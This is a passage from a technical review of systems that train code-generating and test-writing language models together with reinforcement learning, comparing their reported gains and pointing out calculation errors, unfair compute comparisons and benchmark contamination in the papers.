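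The CodeT run improved on both measures, so tests can become more demanding without losing accuracy. The two label-free runs in the table ended with the same average code score even though their test accuracy on LiveCodeBench differed by 23 points, so test accuracy alone is evidently a weak predictor of how much the coder learns.

### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

A fixed selector can get worse as the coder and tester change. Suppose the coder writes two copies of A, one of D and one of E, and the tester writes the four tests from the first table. MaxPass selects the two correct programs. Later, the coder writes two copies of A and two of C. All four programs tie, so MaxPass selects them all, and half are wrong. If the tester then adds another test that ignores "distinct", such as [4, 9, 9] with expected output 9, MaxPass selects only the wrong programs.

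Fan and colleagues observed selector drift when they tracked ZeroCoder's fixed selectors on 300 training problems. The share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated and sometimes rose.

A rise in the selector's error, the share of selected programs that are wrong, is a good warning sign, but this error also depends on the coder. Suppose correct programs go from 50% to 60% of all samples, while the selected programs go from 70% to 72% correct. The selector's error falls from 30% to 28%, but its advantage over a random choice shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Plotting the share of wrong programs among all samples beside the selector's error would separate changes in the coder from changes in the selector.

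Fan and colleagues' remedy is to retune B4 before every training step on ten labelled problems:

1. The current model writes programs and tests for the ten problems, and the system runs them to get ten passing matrices.
2. B4 chooses a program for each problem under 80 settings, which combine ten values of $\beta_0$ with eight values of $\alpha$.
3. The reference tests show which of the chosen programs are correct.
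4. The setting with the most correct choices determines the rewards for that training step.

This takes only 2% of the training time. The selection error stayed lower than with the fixed selectors, and using 50 or 100 labelled problems made little difference.

Ten problems are enough to reject a setting that fails almost everywhere, which is probably most of what B4 needs. But they can't rank good settings precisely, because the score can take only 11 values and has a standard error of about 15 points for a setting that is right 60% of the time. The best setting's score also overestimates the selector's accuracy, because it is the highest of 80.

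Rare failures are likely to go undetected. If a misreading affects 5% of tasks, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten problems is affected, and if it affects 20%, the chance is still 11%. The ten problems also come from the filtered training set, so they don't represent the tasks that the filter removed. And because they are also used for direct rewards, the coder may learn to solve them better than the rest, which would make them less useful for calibration as training goes on.

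The test-quality figures don't show a large benefit from recalibration itself. When the same ten labels were used only for rewards, B4(5,3) reached 82.7% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, compared with 85.8% for the recalibrated version, and the mutation scores were equal. Most of the recovery from 68.4% therefore came from either the labelled rewards or variation between runs.

### Judging tests by what a coder learns from them

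The most direct check is to freeze the tests, train a fresh coder on them and see how well it does. Wang and colleagues did this in the Code-A1 paper with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which averaged 51.21 before training:

| Source of the fixed tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tester | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| Tester trained by imitation | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
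| "Human-written" tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Tester trained with Code-A1 | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |

Code-A1's tests do best in this comparison, which avoids most of the problems above because it needs no artificial bugs or stored wrong programs and starts every coder from the same weights. But the comparison isn't very sensitive. The untrained tester's tests already produced about three quarters of the best improvement, and Code-A1's tests lead the human-written ones by half a point, with no repeated runs to show how much of that is chance.

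It is also unclear from the experiment's description whether a reference solution was first used to remove or correct wrong tests. If it was, the scores mostly compare the testers' inputs. The result also depends on the coder, since a stronger one might already pass the tests that helped a 1.5B model.

A full training run is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint, and even mutation testing is slow. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read the code and a new test, without running either, and predict whether the test will run successfully, cover more code and catch more altered copies of the code. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69. That may be good enough for a rough first filter, but not for detecting a shift of a few points between checkpoints. Because the model learned from earlier tests, it could also become less accurate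 as the tester's style changes, much as a fixed pool of wrong programs does.

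## How large are the reported gains, and what do they show?

The abstracts report code-generation gains of 5.3% for CURE, up to 14.5% for ZeroCoder and 19.63% for Sol-Ver. CURE's figure is in percentage points, while the other two are relative increases. In percentage points, the three gains are almost equal, at 5.3, 5.1 and 5.7. Absolute scores before and after training are therefore a better guide, though they also depend on what each paper measured.

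### Precursors with a fixed source of tests

Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, automated only the supply of tests. They collected function signatures with matching unit tests, then used the tests to reward a code generator. The method improved a pre-trained code model by up to 9.9% and outperformed two earlier reinforcement learning methods by up to 4.3%.

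Three systems from 2024 came closer to co-training. According to the CURE paper by Wang and colleagues, O1-Coder trained a model to write tests by imitating tests derived from ground-truth code. CodeDPO and DSTC had a model write both programs and tests, then trained it to prefer the programs that did better. CodeDPO ranks programs with a method like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive. Roughly, a program gets more credit for passing tests that other good programs pass.

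Fan and colleagues criticize CodeDPO, DSTC and the 2023 system because their source of tests stays fixed while the coder improves. Lin and colleagues make the same argument for Sol-Ver over CodeDPO, but their main experiments don't compare the two.

### FixAudit learns to repair programs

Choosing among several programs, as CURE does, can't help if they are all wrong. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, train a model to repair one program instead. In their system, FixAudit, the same model serves as a Fixer, which repairs programs, and an Auditor, which reads a program and writes tests to break it. Training has four stages:

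1. The model learns to predict what a program returns, and to work out the right output from a task description. It imitates about 32,000 correct answers from the larger model QwQ-32B.
2. The Fixer repairs programs that fail a public test, meaning one supplied openly with the task. It earns 1 if the program now passes that test and still passes every test it passed before, and 0 otherwise.
3. The Auditor writes tests for the repaired program, and a reference solution checks their expected outputs. A correct test earns 0.5 if the program fails it, plus 0.5 for each of several alternative repairs that also fail it.
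4. The Fixer repairs the program again with the Auditor's test as a hint. Its reward comes from hidden ground-truth tests.

In one published example, the task is to find the integer nearest to X that is not on a list of excluded numbers, choosing the smaller in a tie. If X is 1 and the list contains only 1, the answer is 0. The first repair considered only positive numbers and returned 2. The Auditor wrote a test with this input, and the Fixer then allowed zero.

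FixAudit, trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, solved an average of 34.7% of problems on four competition benchmarks. A CURE model that Tang and colleagues trained on the same tasks as FixAudit solved 23.1%. The untrained 7B model solved 13.4%, and the untrained 32B model from the same family solved 25.2%. But FixAudit and CURE could each call their model 20 times per problem, while the untrained models answered once.

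Extra computation doesn't explain the whole lead over the 32B model. FixAudit had already reached 30.0% after one cycle of four calls, and four calls to a 7B model use about as much computation as one call to a 32B model if the responses are equally long. FixAudit could also run the public tests before submitting an answer, while the untrained models could not. CURE's selection, as the paper describes it, doesn't use the public tests either, so the comparison with CURE isn't entirely fair even when both methods make the same number of calls.

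Hiding the program from the Auditor lowered FixAudit's average to 30.0%, and skipping the imitation stage lowered it to 27.6%. Both averages are still above CURE's, so neither white-box testing nor the larger teacher explains the whole difference. The method also raised the score of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, from 4.6% to 11.2%.

The Auditor's tests worked better as hints than as requirements. When the Fixer had to pass them during training, the average fell to 31.1%, because a failure could easily mean that the test was wrong. Of the 1,039 tests on the APPS benchmark that the researchers could check, 254 had a wrong expected output, while only 134 were correct and exposed a bug.

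### CVeDRL trains a very small tester

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains only a 0.6-billion-parameter tester. It reads a task and a solution assumed to be correct. Its tests earn reward if they run, pass and cover many branches of the code. The reward rises steeply near full coverage and is larger for more complex programs.

On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, training raised the share of CVeDRL's tests that passed from 40.3% to 83.7%. GPT-4o's share was 66.1%, but its tests averaged 6.1 assertions, compared with 3.1 for CVeDRL. If a test passes only when every assertion in it holds, and errors are independent, about 94% of each model's assertions were correct. Most of CVeDRL's apparent lead over GPT-4o could therefore come from writing shorter tests. By the same calculation, about 77% of the untrained model's assertions were correct, so training still improved it a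 great deal.

The effect on choosing programs was smaller. A random choice among GPT-4o-mini's programs for MBPP+ was correct 71.3% of the time. Tests from the untrained 0.6B model raised this to 73.7%, and tests from CVeDRL raised it to 76.9%. CVeDRL's reward gives no credit for exposing a wrong program, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has difficulty judging whether a solution is correct. They suggest adding altered programs to training.

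### The systems side by side

The table gives one model per system. Scores are percentages before and after training unless noted.

| System | Year | Starting model | Roles trained | Trusted information | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorinski and colleagues | 2023 | A pre-trained code model | Coder | Automatically collected tests | Up to 9.9% better | Not trained |
| Sol-Ver | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Both | None | 18.2 → 27.2 (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 → 41.5 (correct outputs) |
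| CURE | 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Both | Ground-truth tests | 35.8 → 42.1 (five benchmarks) | 40.2 → 82.9 (test accuracy) |
| ATGen | 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tester | Reference solutions, human-written tests | Not trained | 14.4 → 37.0 (buggy programs exposed) |
| UTRL | 2026 | Two copies of Qwen3-4B | Both | Reference solutions | 7 or 8 → 15.3 (TACO) | 9.8 → 14.9 (correct program chosen) |
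| ReVeal | 2026 | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Both | Reference solutions, ground-truth tests | 31.1 → 34.8 (LiveCodeBench, first program) | About 50 → 88 (test accuracy) |
| Code-A1 | 2026 | Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Both | Reference solutions | 68.4 → 70.7 (three benchmarks) | 28.7 → 37.2 (test accuracy) |
| ZeroCoder | 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Both | None | 34.7 → 35.1–39.8 (six groups of problems) | 43.6 → 48.8–53.9 (mean of accuracy and mutation score) |
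| ZeroCoder, recalibrated | 2026 | The same | Both | Ten labelled problems | 34.7 → 42.2 | 43.6 → 54.1 |
| ACE | 2026 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Both | Ground-truth tests | 32.4 → 37.5 (LiveCodeBench) | Writes inputs only |
| FixAudit | 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Both | Reference solutions, ground-truth tests, a 32B teacher | 13.4 → 34.7 (one call before, up to 20 after) | 70.8–75.6 after training (correct tests) |
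| CVeDRL | 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | Tester | Solutions taken as correct | Not trained | 40.3 → 83.7 (tests that pass, MBPP+) |

The systems can't be ranked by these scores, because the same untrained model scores very differently from paper to paper. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct gets 29.8% on LiveCodeBench in the CURE paper, 17.9% in the FixAudit paper and 15.1% in the ZeroCoder paper. The papers use different sets of LiveCodeBench problems. On MBPP, the same model gets 68.0% in the CURE paper and 83.6% in the ZeroCoder paper, a gap larger than almost every code gain in the table. Differences in prompts and sampling methods probably account for much of that gap.

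Only Sol-Ver and the label-free version of ZeroCoder train both the code generator and the test generator without trusted tests or programs. CURE avoids reference solutions because they are costly to collect, but Lee and colleagues argue for UTRL on the grounds that tests are costly and tasks with solutions are "readily available at large scale". Whether tests or solutions are cheaper to collect presumably depends on the set of tasks.

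The inputs a trained test generator uses can also give a misleading idea of what its training required. Liang and colleagues give the example of PyTester, which needs only a description and a function signature to write a test, although its training involved running reference code.

Most of these models have at most 14 billion parameters. ReVeal's has 32 billion, and the ExecCritic experiments on software repair used one with 35 billion. The Sol-Ver, CURE and UTRL papers include co-authors from Meta, ByteDance and Microsoft, but their training experiments use fairly small open-weight models. These results are weak evidence about how such training would work on the strongest current models.

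### Why test scores rise more than code scores

Test scores usually improve more than code scores. CURE's 14B model gained 42.8 points in test accuracy and 6.3 in code accuracy. This is partly because testers start from a lower level. Without step-by-step reasoning or voting, Sol-Ver's starting model solved 38.6% of MBPP tasks but wrote fully correct tests for only 18.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that its original training data contained much less test-writing than programming.

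Some early gains may also come from learning the answer format. In two comparison runs for ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only as a coder. The accuracy of the tests it wrote on LiveCodeBench still rose from 17.5% to 46.1% and 52.9%, while co-training raised it to between 64.7% and 70.6%. More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without any training in test writing. On MBPP, however, coder-only training raised test accuracy by at most 3 points, compared with at least 24 for co-training, so learning the format can't explain all of the gains.

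ZeroCoder's 4B model is an exception to this pattern. Without labels, it gained 3 to 4 points in code, but its average test score rose by at most half a point. It already wrote tests with 99.4% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

### Checking the percentages

Sol-Ver's headline figures are averages of the relative changes printed in its main results table. The last column below shows each change recalculated as a percentage of the starting score.

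| Sol-Ver measure | Before | After | Printed change | Change relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, MBPP | 38.60 | 41.00 | 6.17% | 6.2% |
| Code, LiveCodeBench | 18.23 | 27.24 | 33.08% | 49.4% |
| Test accuracy, MBPP | 42.68 | 51.76 | 17.54% | 21.3% |
| Test accuracy, LiveCodeBench | 20.14 | 41.50 | 51.47% | 106.1% |
| Wrong programs accepted, MBPP | 12.75 | 9.60 | 24.71% | 24.7% lower |
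| Wrong programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.76 | 18.63 | 10.26% | 10.3% lower |

The printed 33.08% is the gain divided by the final score. A relative improvement should be divided by the starting score, which gives 49%. The two test-accuracy figures have the same error. With the usual calculation, the average code gain would be 27.8% instead of 19.63%.

The abstract's 17.49% improvement in test generation is the average of two reductions in wrong programs accepted, 24.71% and 10.26%. It leaves out the rise in test accuracy, which averages 64% relative to the starting scores. Lin and colleagues therefore understate their relative gains, though this doesn't affect the absolute scores.

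Fan and colleagues report that ZeroCoder achieves an average relative test gain of 58.2% without labels, but this average comes mostly from the smallest model. The gains were about 157% for the 1.5B model, 0.6% for the 4B model and 17% for the 7B model. The 1.5B model's relative gain was so large because it started at only 17.6%.

In their headline result for UTRL, Lee and colleagues report that the trained tester improved the choice among several programs 3.1 times as much as the untrained one did. When the testers chose among Qwen3-8B's programs, the untrained tester raised accuracy 1.8 points above that of a random choice and the trained tester raised it 6.9 points, 3.8 times as much. With Qwen3-14B's programs, the gains were 2.7 and 6.6 points, a ratio of 2.4. Such ratios can vary a lot when the smaller gain is only about 2 points.

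### When a 3B model beats a 7B model

Code-A1 started from code-specialised models, which also affects its comparison with CURE's smaller models. Code-A1's 3B coder averages 66.15% over three benchmarks, while CURE's ReasonFlux-Coder-7B averages 64.33%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting models affect the comparison, but still take the result as evidence that adversarial training is more efficient.

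| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, untrained | 77.63 | 63.12 | 41.78 | 60.84 |
| The same after Code-A1 training | 83.52 | 69.07 | 45.85 | 66.15 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 76.62 | 69.88 | 46.49 | 64.33 |

The 3B model's lead over ReasonFlux-Coder-7B comes entirely from HumanEval+, where it was already ahead before training. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B is slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks. CURE trained on competition problems, while Code-A1 trained on short functions like those in HumanEval+.

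The comparison of the smallest models is just as hard to interpret. Code-A1's 1.5B coder scores 56.95%, close to the 58.29% of ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. But the 4B model is a much better tester. Its test accuracy multiplied by its mutation score is 21.30%, compared with 7.14% for Code-A1. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the long reasoning that the 4B model's starting model had already learned. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same starting model and the same tasks.

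### How much of the gain comes from co-training?

A comparison with the untrained model includes everything that reinforcement learning teaches. A better baseline trains the coder in the same way on supplied tests. In the Code-A1 experiments, this baseline accounts for more than 80% of the coder's gain:

| Code-A1 model | Gain from supplied tests | Gain from Code-A1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
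| 1.5B | 5.02 | 5.74 | 0.72 |
| 3B | 4.30 | 5.31 | 1.01 |
| 7B | 2.02 | 2.37 | 0.35 |

UTRL's coder performed almost as well as one trained with ground-truth tests, and the first program ReVeal generates for a problem was slightly better than its baseline's. These results are much stronger evidence that co-training can match training on supplied tests than that it can do better. Co-training is still useful where tests are scarce, and it also produces a unit-test generator.

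Differences of less than a point are hard to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues average 32 answers per problem for Code-A1, which reduces noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems or from differences between training runs. The 7B coder leads the supplied-test baseline by 0.53 points on HumanEval+, equivalent to less than one of its 164 problems. All three model sizes show a small lead, so the effect may be real, but estimating it would require repeated training runs.

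FixAudit's lead over CURE on CodeContests is convincing, but its lead over Specine on LiveCodeBench is doubtful. On CodeContests, FixAudit solved 51 of 165 problems and CURE solved about 20, a gap far too large to be sampling noise. The LiveCodeBench percentages correspond to 112 problems. FixAudit solved 37 of them, and Specine, which rewrites the task description and generates a new program, solved 34. A version of FixAudit trained only in the first two stages also solved 37, so the Auditor didn't increase the number of problems solved there.

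### Contamination and unequal computation

A model's original training data may include a benchmark's problems or solutions. This contamination inflates scores before and after reinforcement learning, so it distorts gains less than absolute scores. It can still inflate gains if reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to reproduce a memorised solution.

The papers take different precautions against leakage. Tang and colleagues removed 482 of 7,463 training problems whose text overlapped with the evaluation problems. Fan and colleagues evaluated on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. Most of these appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, but all of them appeared before Qwen3 was released in April 2025, so the dates give much less protection for ZeroCoder's 4B Qwen3 model. CURE's version of LiveCodeBench also predates the Qwen2.5 models it uses.

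Unequal computation can affect comparisons with stronger models, as in FixAudit. In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B writing the tests, beat GPT-4o by 7.0 points. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs per task, while GPT-4o wrote one. Each OpenAI model cost about half a cent per task on average, so the comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between them on price. But the figure for GPT-4o-mini is roughly the cost of its 16 programs alone, which suggests that it excludes the cost of running ReasonFlux-Coder-4B.
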